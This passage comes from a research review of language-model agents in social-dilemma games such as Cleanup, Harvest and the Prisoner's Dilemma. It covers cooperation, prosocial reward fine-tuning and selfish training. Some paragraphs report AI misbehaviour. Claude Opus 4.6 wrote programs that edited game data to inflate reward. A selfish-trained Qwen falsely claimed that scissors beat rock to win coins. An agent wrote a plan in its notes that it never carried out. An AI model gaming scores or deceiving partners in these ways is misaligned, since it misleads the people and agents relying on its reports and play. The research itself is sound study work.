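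An agent's notes are also unreliable evidence that it will cooperate. One GLM-5.3-Flash agent planned to make a tool and clear a stretch of river in the third trial, but cleared no waste.

### Why every orchard ran out

In OpenHarvest, an apple's point value depends on its colour and ripeness, and agents have to learn these values by eating. But the prompt explains the main rule of the commons, which is how regrowth depends on the apples left nearby. The models therefore started out knowing something that small agents have to learn by trial and error.

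Every team still ate its last apple before the trial ended. The GPT and open-weight models stripped the orchard early in each trial and did not improve with experience. Claude Opus 5.5 made the orchard last much longer. After the first trial, one of its agents wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." But its orchards lasted longest in the second trial and then began to run out sooner. From the third trial on, almost all its agents had decided that restraint didn't benefit them. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do."

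The five competing agents were copies of the same model. Each agent that concluded restraint was not worthwhile and gave it up made that conclusion more accurate for the other four.

The conclusion was probably correct from a selfish point of view. Guo and colleagues tested the incentives by telling some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the whole group and others only about their own score. In OpenHarvest, selfish agents scored higher than cooperative ones regardless of how many of their teammates were cooperative. In OpenCleanup, a selfish agent scored higher than a cooperative one when the other four agents were cooperative. But a lone cooperator among selfish agents scored higher than an agent in an entirely selfish team, because apples grow only if someone cleans.

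Claude Opus 5.5 also had the highest return in OpenHarvest, but only part of its lead came from protecting the orchard. Dividing each model's average return by its average points per apple gives a rough count of the apples each agent ate:

| Model | Return per agent | Points per apple | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 16 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.69 | 13 |
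| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 0.61 | 14 |

Claude's agents had a 63% higher return than Gemma's but ate only about 18% more apples. Most of the difference in return came from eating apples at the ripeness that gave the most reward, so a high return in this game is weak evidence of restraint.

### One cooperator among four other models

Guo and colleagues also ran mixed teams, in which one Claude Opus 5.5 agent played with four teammates: DeepSeek, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6-Sol.

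In OpenCleanup, Claude's share of the cleaning in a mixed team grew over the trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. Claude's agent wrote "D never cleans" about one teammate but kept cleaning. It earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most from being in the mixed team. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's.

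In OpenHarvest, the mixed team exhausted the orchard as quickly as teams of the other models did, and Claude's return fell to their level. Claude's agent still waited for apples to reach their most valuable stage but no longer left any to regrow. In one game it wrote that "leaving apples there to regrow is futile."

The difference between a public good and a commons largely explains this contrast. In Cleanup, an agent can make up for a teammate that doesn't clean by cleaning twice as much, but in Harvest, leaving apples on the tree can't make up for a teammate that eats everything, because the teammate will eat those apples too.

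Self-interest might explain Claude's cleaning, even though it looks like a sacrifice. An agent that wants apples has reason to clean if nobody else will do enough of it. Self-interest would also fit Claude's behavior in OpenHarvest, where the selfish choice is to strip the patches, as Claude eventually did. But this explanation is also uncertain, because the incentive measurements came from GPT-6-Luna and some of Claude's teammates did clean. Researchers could test it by adding scripted agents that keep the river clean and seeing whether Claude still cleans.

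Claude's results in the mixed teams also fit the earlier prediction about guilt and envy, though nobody measured either in Claude.

### Policing the orchard

A restrained agent can protect a commons if it can stop the others from taking too much. In Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest, one envious agent among five protected the commons by fining agents that overharvested, though envious agents failed to protect it in some later versions.

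OpenHarvest agents can also punish each other with a beam that sends its target back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps. Agents lose no points for firing it. OpenCleanup has no beam that affects other agents, so cleaners cannot punish free-riders.

The models used the beam, but it is unclear how often they used it to protect apples, because Guo and colleagues don't report how many times agents fired or at whom. They do reproduce the full prompt that one GPT-6-Sol agent received at step 40 of a first trial. By then, other agents had sent it back to a starting point three times. The agent had also fired at step 10, when the nearest patch was still mostly full, which looks more like competition for apples than punishment for overharvesting.

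Claude's agent made the one clear attempt at policing, in a mixed team. It identified one teammate as the main cause of the stripped patches, fired at that teammate, and later wrote, "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it."

The beam is a much weaker deterrent than the fine in the original game. An agent that eats 14 apples in the first 65 steps loses the chance to eat two or three more when it is frozen for 12 steps, and then has to walk back. The fine deducted 50 points. Hughes and colleagues' agents also had many episodes to learn to avoid fines, while a language model agent has five trials and may not realise why another agent fired at it.

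Older models were more willing to police when told whom to watch. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) tested agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Commons Harvest. Three agents shared six apple trees and chose high-level actions such as walking to a position or immobilising another player, which removed that player for five steps. In one scenario, all three agents knew that one of them, called Pedro, was selfish. The other two aimed 86% of their attacks at him. Random targeting would give about 50%, since each had two possible targets. The study didn't include a comparison with a Pedro who harvested carefully, so the agents may have been reacting to the label more than to what he did.

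Agents earned least when the prompt told them to be cooperative, more when it told them to be selfish and most when it gave them no personality. Mosquera and colleagues attribute this mainly to the cooperative agents seldom attacking others, apparently because the models took cooperation to mean not attacking. The instruction to cooperate also did little to make agents show restraint, since they moved towards the last apple on a tree about equally often under every personality.

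A cooperative prompt can therefore remove the behaviour that protected Harvest in the small-agent experiment. But attacks may have raised returns simply by removing agents from the game temporarily, whether or not those agents had overharvested. The time-out beam raised returns this way for Perolat and colleagues' small agents.

Mosquera and colleagues also had two language model agents play on the same map as two small RL agents trained to harvest greedily and attack. The RL agents earned more on average and attacked almost five times as often, though many of their shots had no target. In half the games, at least one language model agent still out-earned an RL agent.

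### A model that always chose to clean

An agent can also appear cooperative without doing anything useful. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) gave seven copies of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, the basic actions in Cleanup, such as moving, turning and firing the cleaning beam. Over 5,250 decisions, the untrained model fired the cleaning beam 95.8% of the time and did nothing the rest of the time, never moving or turning.

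These agents chose the cleaning action more often than any others in the gridworld experiments, but they mostly fired at sand. In one example, an agent faced west while all the waste it could see was to the north, even though its prompt included both facts. Agents also fired when they could see no waste, and the group collected no apples.

Mao and Perrault think the model chose the action whose name best matched the idea of a dirty river. That explanation fits Cleanup but may be incomplete. In Overcooked, a cooking game, the same model chose "east" 59% of the time, though that word has no obvious link to the game. The model may have tended to repeat one default action, which in Cleanup happened to have a prosocial name.

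Reinforcement learning on these basic actions made the habit slightly stronger, raising the share to 98.4%. The training method plays several episodes in parallel and compares their results. If episode $k$ earns the team $R_k$ apples, each agent's choices in that episode get the score

$$\hat A_k = \frac{R_k-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation across the parallel episodes. Four episodes that earn 100, 80, 60 and 40 apples get scores of about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, and training makes the choices in the first two more likely. When every episode earns zero, there is no difference to learn from.

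To address this problem, the software lists only the actions currently possible at each decision, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch of waste, and carries out the necessary moves itself. Mao and Perrault also gave each agent its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the shared model. The table shows the average number of apples the team collected per episode.

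| Version of Qwen3-4B | Cleanup | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Basic actions, untrained or trained | 0 | 0 |
| Menu, untrained | 0 | 77 |
| Menu, trained with one adapter for all agents | 0.1 | 90 |
| Menu, trained with one adapter per agent | 93 | 96 |

Cleanup needs some agents to clean while others eat, and a single adapter couldn't perform both roles. In OpenCleanup, five identical copies of Claude Opus 5.5 divided the roles by watching which tools the others were using and picking different ones.

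### What the shared reward produced

All of Mao and Perrault's trained agents learned from the team's total reward. As in the small-agent experiments, this reward was the same for an idle agent as for a busy one, so the researchers looked at what each agent did.

In the Cleanup run examined, three agents ate, three cleaned and ate nothing, and one hardly moved. Nobody had assigned these roles. The high return in this run did reflect cooperation, but only among six of the seven agents.

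In Overcooked, two cooks earn a shared reward by delivering onion soup. In one layout, each cook can reach everything needed to make soup alone. The trained pair delivered 6.8 soups per episode there, compared with 0.2 before training. But one cook did nearly all the work while the other chose to wait 72% of the time, and they never passed each other anything. In a second layout, neither cook can finish a soup alone. Trained pairs delivered 7.6 soups there, and a trained cook playing without its partner delivered none, so those deliveries depended on cooperation.

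Commons Harvest had the reverse problem, because behaviour changed a lot while reward changed less. Untrained agents had exhausted all six patches by about step 200. After training, about 2.5 patches survived until the episode ended at step 400. Mao and Perrault describe the reward as nearly flat, although the number of apples rose 28%, from 77 to 98. Even that increase does not show that some patches now survived.

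They describe the change in Harvest as restraint, because about two agents harvested while the rest waited. But the idle cook in Overcooked also waited, and an agent that has learned to leave the work to teammates would look restrained in Harvest. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether the waiting agents start eating when a patch is full and stop again when it runs low. An agent that waits in both cases has learned to be passive, even if its waiting protects the apples.

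### Policies written as code

Instead of choosing thousands of separate actions, a language model can write a program that plays the whole game. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Víctor Gallego asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a Python policy that all ten agents in Cleanup would run. Each model then revised its program three times. After each attempt, it saw either the average reward alone or the average reward plus measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. In both versions of the experiment, its instructions were to maximise reward per agent.

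| Model and feedback | Group reward per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, reward only | 1.79 | 0.13 |
| Gemini, with social measures | 2.75 | 0.54 |
| Claude, reward only | 1.14 | −0.47 |
| Claude, with social measures | 1.37 | 0.09 |

The equality score can fall below zero here because agents can lose points. The social measures raised the values in both columns for both models, but each figure comes from only three runs, and the ranges for Gemini overlap.

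Gallego explains the gain by the fact that two opposite mistakes can produce the same average reward. If too few agents clean, apples stop growing, and if too many do, the reward lost to cleaning exceeds the reward from the extra apples. Low sustainability suggests too little cleaning, and low equality suggests too much, because the cleaners give up reward to grow apples that others eat. When given these extra measures, the models wrote programs that sent more agents to the river as pollution rose. When given only the reward, they wrote programs with fixed roles, including one in which only four of the ten agents could ever clean. In Gathering, a simpler apple game without this ambiguity, the extra measures made almost no difference for either model.

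Fairness motivates small agents with guilt, but in this experiment Gemini and Claude used it only as information, to find a mistake in a plan for earning more.

Social measures can also improve without any cooperation, so high scores alone don't show that agents cooperated. In a separate test, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to exploit the setup. It wrote five programs that changed the game's data directly, such as by clearing all the waste or making apples appear on every step. Some of these programs raised both the agent's reward and the social measures.

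All ten agents run the same program and can see the whole map, so they don't have to deal with free-riders. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the programs differ, using simple repeated games instead of gridworlds. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote hundreds of strategies under instructions to be either collective or selfish. In a simulated population of 512 users, each user chose a model and one of the two attitudes, and tended to copy users who earned more. The table shows where the population ended up. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled from 0% for the worst possible to 100% for the best.

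| Game and group size | Users with a collective strategy | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, groups of 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods, groups of 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Commons, groups of 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Commons, groups of 64 | 19% | 15% |

When groups have four players, some consist entirely of collective strategies by chance. Those strategies earn a lot, and other users copy them. In groups of 64 this almost never happens, so nearly every collective strategy plays alongside selfish ones that earn more. Willis and colleagues also found that different models produced different strategies when instructed to be collective. In the public goods game, Gemini's typical collective strategy in a group of four contributed only if all three other players had contributed in the previous round, whereas Claude's and GPT's were closer to contributing if at least one had.

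## Fine-tuning language models on explicit prosocial rewards

Fine-tuning lets researchers choose a motive for a language model, which they did not do for the agents in OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest. They write a prosocial motive as a numerical reward and train the model on it, as designers do with small agents. In the most direct transfer so far, a team defined moral rewards for small agents in 2023 and later used them to train a language model.

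### Moral rewards for small agents

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) turned ideas from moral philosophy into rewards for pairs of small agents. These agents were simpler than the gridworld agents. Each kept a table of the reward it expected from cooperating or defecting, given both players' last moves, and updated it over 10,000 rounds.

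| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both players' payoffs |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting on a partner that cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | $1-\lvert r_i-r_j\rvert/(r_i+r_j)$ |

These rewards replace the agent's own points instead of adding to them as guilt and envy do, so the points a deontological or kind agent earns don't count toward its reward.

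In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents learned to defect against everyone. Utilitarian, deontological and kind agents cooperated with everyone, so a selfish partner exploited them in all 100 runs. The deontological result is odd because that agent's reward doesn't penalize defecting against a defector. Cooperating and defecting both earn 0 in that case, so the agent's choice must depend on incidental details of the learning process.

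Of these agents, the equality agent is the closest to an inequity-averse one. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 1. The equality reward is therefore 1 when both players make the same move and 0.4 when they don't, so the agent does best by matching its partner. It defected against selfish agents in every run, and they never exploited it. But it gets the same reward for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation, and pairs of equality agents ended up defecting in half the runs. With longer training, the equality agents slowly moved towards cooperation.

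Tennant and colleagues also mixed equality with kindness, rescaled so that cooperating is worth 1. With weights of $b$ on equality and $1-b$ on kindness, cooperating with a defector is worth $1-0.6b$ and defecting against one is worth $b$, so the agent should defect against a defector only if $b$ is above 0.625. With equal weights, the mixed agent played just like the kind one, and only very high weights on equality made it more defensive.

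A year later, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) put agents like these into groups of 16. Each agent saw every other agent's last move and then picked a partner. Half of each group had the same reward, and the other half included antisocial agents, such as one rewarded for exploiting cooperators. Some types of moral agent steered selfish agents towards cooperation, which none had managed in the fixed pairs. One likely reason is that agents have a selfish motive to look cooperative when others can choose a different partner.

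### The same rewards for a language model

The team then fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt showed the payoffs as a grid, included both players' previous moves, and used the labels "action1" for cooperating and "action2" for defecting. The model replied with one label and no reasoning. In the main experiments, its opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move. The team trained the model with PPO for 1,000 episodes, changing only an adapter about 5% the size of the model.

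In this version, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. The researchers tried four rewards: the selfish one, the utilitarian one, a deontological penalty of 3, and the model's own points combined with that penalty. The table shows the value of each reward when the opponent cooperated in the previous round.

| This round | Selfish | Utilitarian | Deontological | Combined |
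|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Only the opponent defects | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the model defects | 4 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | −3 | −2 |

Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating earns the model 2 more than defecting, whether the opponent cooperates in that round (6 against 4) or defects (4 against 2), because it lowers the model's own score by 1 point and raises the opponent's by 3. With two players, this reward is the weighted-sum version of SVO at 45°, multiplied by a constant. So a language model has in effect been trained on one version of the SVO reward used in small agents, though under another name.

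The other two moral rewards depend on the opponent's previous move. If the opponent defected, the deontological column is 0 in every row, and the combined column matches the selfish one. The combined reward therefore favours cooperating by 2 points after the opponent has cooperated and defecting by 1 point after it has defected, which trains the model to play tit-for-tat.

### What the model learned

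With the selfish reward, the model came to defect nearly 100% of the time. The researchers describe this as an equilibrium, but it is a poor way to earn points against a tit-for-tat opponent. Over five rounds against one that starts by cooperating, constant cooperation earns 15 points and constant defection earns 8. The model probably defected because training scored each reply only on that round's points, so it never learned that defecting would reduce its points in later rounds. The small agents had essentially the same reward formula but a longer horizon.

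The moral rewards also worked as intended. With the deontological reward, the model quickly learned almost never to defect on a cooperator. It also learned to cooperate in general, which the reward didn't require. An update that makes "action1" more likely after one history probably makes it more likely after others too, because the same weights process all of them. With the utilitarian reward, the model reached mutual cooperation.

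With the combined reward, the model avoided defecting on cooperators but cooperated only about half the time overall. Two tit-for-tat players would do the same from a random start. If both cooperated last time, they keep cooperating; if both defected, they keep defecting; and if only one defected, they take turns defecting. Reciprocity protected the model from exploitation but could not restore mutual cooperation if either player started by defecting.

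The results were similar when two language models learned at the same time, though models with the utilitarian or combined reward defected slightly more.

The researchers also tested whether a moral reward could undo selfish training. They rewarded the model for its own points for 500 episodes, then gave it a deontological or utilitarian reward for another 500. Cooperation rose during the second phase but stayed below the level of models given the moral reward from the start. In later tests, though, the two groups played similarly. The moral phase was only half as long as in the main experiments, so the lower cooperation during training may not mean that the selfish habit was hard to remove.

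This experiment can't show whether training works better than prompting. The researchers described the two moral values in the untrained model's prompt, but the model seldom gave a valid reply with or without the description. The larger models in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* could follow a described disposition, but nobody fine-tuned them on a matching reward.

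The two methods also use the prompt differently. The SVO prompt told models that their recorded choices "reflect your social preferences", which matched the desired behaviour. The prompt for Gemma asked which action would achieve the highest possible score, regardless of the reward used in training. A Gemma model with utilitarian training that cooperates with a constant defector therefore answers its prompt's question incorrectly.

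### A principle or a habit?

To test how far the training carried over, the researchers had each model play the Prisoner's Dilemma and four other games, with the moves relabeled "action3" and "action4", against an opponent that moved at random. The table shows how the utilitarian reward applies to each game. The last two columns give the average total payoff from each move when the opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

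| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Average if the model cooperates | Average if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

In the first three games, a model that always cooperates looks like a good utilitarian. In Defective Coordination, the best outcome for both players is mutual "defection", so a model that had learned to maximise the total payoff would switch moves. The researchers found that each model's choices were generally similar across all five games, which suggests that the utilitarian training taught a habit of cooperating more than a concern for the total payoff.

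Every model transferred its behaviour reasonably well by the deontological standard. This standard is easier to meet because its norm, "don't defect on a cooperator", concerns moves instead of payoffs. It requires the same move in all five games, so a model can satisfy it by repeating what it has learned.

Further tests show that the habit depended partly on the layout of the prompt. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", each model kept choosing its usual label, so the selfish model appeared very moral and the moral models appeared worse. With the new labels, the models could handle a grid with either its rows or its columns reordered. But when the researchers reversed both, the selfish model chose cooperation as often as it had previously chosen defection, which made it look more cooperative than the utilitarian and deontological models. It had apparently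 learned to prefer the action in a particular corner of the grid.

Other changes to the prompt disrupted the models' behaviour less. The models played almost the same way when the prompt gave the payoffs in sentences instead of a grid. In a version with no numbers, the model shares a flat and can either clean it or wait for its flatmate to do so, which is a small version of the dilemma in Cleanup. Choices there were closer to random, though the moral models still leaned towards cleaning and the selfish one towards waiting.

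The training also affected responses to prompts that contained no payoffs. When a prompt mentioned only a game and two actions, most of the models replied with one of the action labels more than 80% of the time, and the deontological model usually chose "action3". The researchers say this could be cooperation spreading to new situations or just a preference for the lower-numbered label. Selfish training spread too, since the selfish model defected on cooperators more often than chance when the prompt also mentioned the opponent's last move.

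These results qualify one of the main arguments for explicit rewards, that they are transparent. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, a position paper, lists transparency and low cost among their advantages over values that a model picks up implicitly from human ratings. It lists simplicity and inflexibility as weaknesses, and recommends combining explicit rewards with reward models learned from people. Anyone can see from the utilitarian reward's formula that it favors a higher total payoff, but not that a model trained on it may learn to prefer a label or a corner of a grid, so designers still have to test what the model learned.

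### From number games to harmful actions

Gemma is a very small model, and its training covered one two-player game. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) tests the same general method more widely, varying the game's strategic complexity, the model's capability and how natural the test setting is. A language model trained only on numerical games with no moral language took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments unrelated to those games.

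This is the strongest evidence that this type of reward can teach something beyond the game, since a preference for one label or corner would be unlikely to reduce harm in an unrelated environment. But 35% is the best result, not an average, and avoiding harmful actions differs from giving something up to help a group.

The improvement also depended on the training game. Repeated public goods games produced it, but pairwise games about reciprocity did not. One possible reason is that a model that learns tit-for-tat learns to harm a partner who defects, and may carry that behavior over to other settings, while learning to contribute to a group doesn't involve retaliation. The number of players could also matter, because a player in a larger group has to consider several others at once.

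A model might need only a habit to earn the reward in either type of game. If each token contributed to a pot produces more than one token for the group, a reward for the group's total always favours contributing everything, just as the utilitarian reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma always favours cooperating. To find out what makes public goods games more useful, researchers could train one model on a public goods game where the best contribution changes each round, and another on one where it is always the maximum.

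The complexity of the game also had to match the model's ability. One possible reason is the problem Mao and Perrault ran into, that a model learns nothing when all its attempts earn the same score. This would happen to a weak model that always fails a hard game or a strong model that always succeeds at an easy one. If so, a game that taught a small model to cooperate might not work on a much larger one.

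Training on a series of games can also hurt performance. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), language model agents went through a curriculum of increasingly complex games, and their payoffs in a repeated public goods game with punishment fell by 27.4%. By contrast, letting agents send a single word before a four-player Stag Hunt raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. Such a message might help less in a game where greed also gives agents a reason to defect. The curriculum result doesn't contradict *Pedagogical Games*, but it means that practice in public goods games doesn't reliably help by itself.

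*MoralReason* also reported good transfer to unfamiliar dilemmas, but its training and tests both used moral dilemmas described in words. *Pedagogical Games* reported a harder kind of transfer, from numerical payoffs to behaviour in settings that don't resemble a game.

### Training on the choices of a moral player

In supervised fine-tuning, researchers work out the right move and train the model to reproduce it, whereas reinforcement learning scores the moves the model makes. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) used supervised fine-tuning to give a model one of two sets of preferences. The researchers calculated the best strategies for a player with those preferences and used them as training examples.

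One set belongs to *homo economicus*, who cares only about their own payoff. The other belongs to *homo moralis*, who also asks what would happen if everybody acted the same way. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull described such a player in 2013 with the formula

$$(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y)+\kappa\,\pi(x,x),$$

where $\pi(x,y)$ is the player's payoff from choosing $x$ when the other player chooses $y$, and $\kappa$ is the weight on the moral question. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Gemma played, defecting gains the player 1 point, while a world where both cooperate is worth 2 points more to it than one where both defect. Cooperating is therefore better by $2\kappa-(1-\kappa)$, or $3\kappa-1$, so *homo moralis* cooperates whenever $\kappa$ is above one third. This is the same moral question that Piatti and colleagues put into the memory of their fishing agents, but here it shapes the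 training data and is not part of the prompt.

An altruist makes the same choices in this game. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3, so a player who values the other's points more than a third as much as its own should also cooperate. A model that copies these choices could be learning either motive, or neither. The difference would appear only in games where the two motives lead to different moves, which is a reason to train on several games.

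Lu and colleagues started from GPT-4o. They found that it was excessively cooperative and not very sensitive to incentives, while o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff. GPT-4o may therefore have cooperated out of habit rather than in response to the payoffs, as Gemma learned to do. Training on a utility function aims to correct this by using examples in which the right move changes with the payoffs.

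*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* presents this work as a proof of concept for a general procedure. Researchers first have a language model play standard games. GPT-4o played sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. In a trust game, one player sends money, the amount is increased, and the other player decides how much to return. The researchers fit a formal model of preferences to the language model's choices, then use the same kind of formal model to generate examples of the behaviour they want. The proposal cites Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequity aversion, among others, so this procedure could produce a language model that copies the choices of an inequity-averse player.

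The method needs someone to supply the right moves, which is easy when a game has a few possible choices and a known solution. In Cleanup, nobody can write down the ideal action for each of thousands of views of the map, so designers would have to use reinforcement learning or copy the moves of a trained small agent.

### Partners that don't share the reward

A model with a utilitarian reward should be as easy to exploit as the small utilitarian agents were. Against an opponent that always defects, its reward is 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so training pushes it to cooperate. The model then earns no points in the game, while the defector earns 4 every round. If both defected, each would earn 1.

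How often selfish agents exploit moral ones depends on the game. They exploited the small utilitarian and deontological agents in every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in only about 56% of runs of Chicken, where defecting is a bad reply to a defector. In the Stag Hunt, where a selfish player does best by cooperating with a cooperator, they did so in at most 43% of runs. A moral reward is therefore safest, but also least needed, where selfish partners already have some reason to cooperate.

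Designers could respond by making the model's cooperation conditional, as the combined reward does, or by using a learning method that accounts for how the opponent learns. They could also hope that cooperation spreads. *Alignment Propagation* (Zheng, Hsing and colleagues) trains a single "seed" agent to cooperate and lets it influence untrained agents through interaction. The agents interact in a social dilemma, where they broadcast messages to the whole group, and in a world of scarce resources, where they negotiate in pairs.

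Talking may be essential to that effect. In Guo and colleagues' mixed team, where the agents couldn't communicate, two of Claude's teammates almost stopped cleaning even though Claude cleaned. Selfish agents in the small-agent groups of 16 could be influenced without messages, but each agent in those groups could choose whom to play with. An agent in Cleanup can neither talk to its teammates nor choose them, and they can eat the apples it grows without persuading it or being picked as its partner.

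### The rewards that remain untested

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion, or on SVO target angles like those McKee and colleagues used. Mohamed and colleagues point out that a designer can add a social preference either to the reward or to the number that determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces each action, and that neither option is specific to PPO. Training methods for language models use both quantities, so there is no obvious technical obstacle to such an experiment.

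The Prisoner's Dilemma that Gemma played shows what inequity aversion might add. With an envy weight of $\alpha$ and a guilt weight of $\beta$, the model's reward would be:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | $3$ | $-4\alpha$ |
| Model defects | $4-4\beta$ | $1$ |

If guilt is above 0.25, the model does best by cooperating with a cooperator. It always does best by defecting on a defector, however small its envy. Inequity aversion therefore turns the game into a Stag Hunt, in which the model can cooperate without letting a defector exploit it, a protection the utilitarian reward lacks. However, two inequity-averse models can get stuck in mutual defection, as the small equality agents did in half their runs.

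An SVO target of 45° would have much the same effect. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both match the target exactly, and a weight above about 1.3 on the target makes cooperating the better reply to a cooperator. With a 90° target and the same weight, the model would cooperate with everyone, including defectors. A designer could switch between conditional and unconditional cooperation by changing only the target angle, and check whether the trained model's behaviour changed to match.

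Inequity aversion might also suit the way researchers currently fine-tune language models. Gemma learned from the reward for one round at a time, which would not reinforce cleaning the river because the resulting apples appear much later. A guilt penalty arrives much sooner, which seems to be why it helped Hughes and colleagues' agents. A language model with a guilt term might therefore learn to clean from fairly short stretches of play, which would not be enough for a model rewarded only for apples.

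Mao and Perrault's version of Cleanup would be a practical place to test a guilt penalty on a language model, because their 4-billion-parameter model already learned the game from a shared team reward. Researchers could replace that reward with a reward for each agent's own apples and a guilt penalty, to see whether the small-agent formula still works. They would need a comparison group with individual rewards and no guilt penalty, since the model might learn to clean even when rewarded only for its own apples. They would also have to check whether agents stop eating, as small agents did when the guilt weight was too high.

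## Training language models on their own payoffs

A company that fine-tunes a bargaining agent would probably reward it for the deals it gets, with no guilt penalty or utilitarian term. Piche and colleagues tested how such training affects a language model's existing tendency to cooperate, and whether a different learning method can produce cooperation while still rewarding the agent only for its own payoff.

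### Three games for two players

Their agents play ten rounds of each of three text games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and its partner 0.

In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. An item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and both can see all the values. Each player requests a number of each item, and if the requests exceed the supply, the software divides the items in proportion to the requests.

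In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins by the same rule, but each first gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message before making its request, and the software reveals the hands and requests after the round.

The players earn the most if they tell the truth and the one with the winning hand takes every coin, which averages 50 points each per round. But the player with the losing hand can gain 5 points by asking for all ten coins anyway, and the other player then gets 50 fewer. If both always ask for everything, they average 27.5 points each.

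### What selfish training does to cooperation

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters against copies of themselves. Like Mao and Perrault, they compared the results of several games during training, and in their case the games all had the same random draws.

Every model became greedy in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they all started above the greedy payoff and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly scored higher than greedy play before their scores collapsed, while Llama and Gemma scored low from the start and so had little cooperation to lose. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

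Short-sightedness can't fully explain this. Tennant and colleagues' selfish Gemma model learned only from the current round's points, but the training here also rewarded points from later rounds. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) likewise rewarded two small Gemma models for their totals over 20 rounds, and both ended up always defecting. The more likely cause is that ordinary training treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. As long as the partner doesn't reliably retaliate, defecting earns more, and the partner is learning to defect for the same reason.

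Selfish training also taught a model to exploit others. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights stayed fixed and whose reasoning effort was set to low. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to earn more than its opponent. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

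Other kinds of training can lower cooperation too. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven small open models at three stages: after pretraining, after training to imitate example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds of several dilemmas. In the public goods game, when the models could see the last 40 rounds, the pretrained versions contributed 57% to 60% of the time, however much of a contribution returned to the contributor. After imitation training, the rate ranged from 43% at the highest return to 34% at the lowest. The last stage of training changed these rates only slightly.

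The pretrained models cooperated at a steady rate, which suggests that they largely ignored the payoffs. Some of the cooperation that later training removes may therefore not have come from concern for others.

### How Advantage Alignment works

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for small agents, and Piche and colleagues adapted it to language models. The method is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its behaviour changes the other player's.

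The method changes the advantage, the number that determines how strongly the learning algorithm reinforces an action. A player's advantage at step $t$ is how much better the player does after that step's actions than it usually does from the same position. Ordinary training uses only the agent's own advantage, $A^1_t$.

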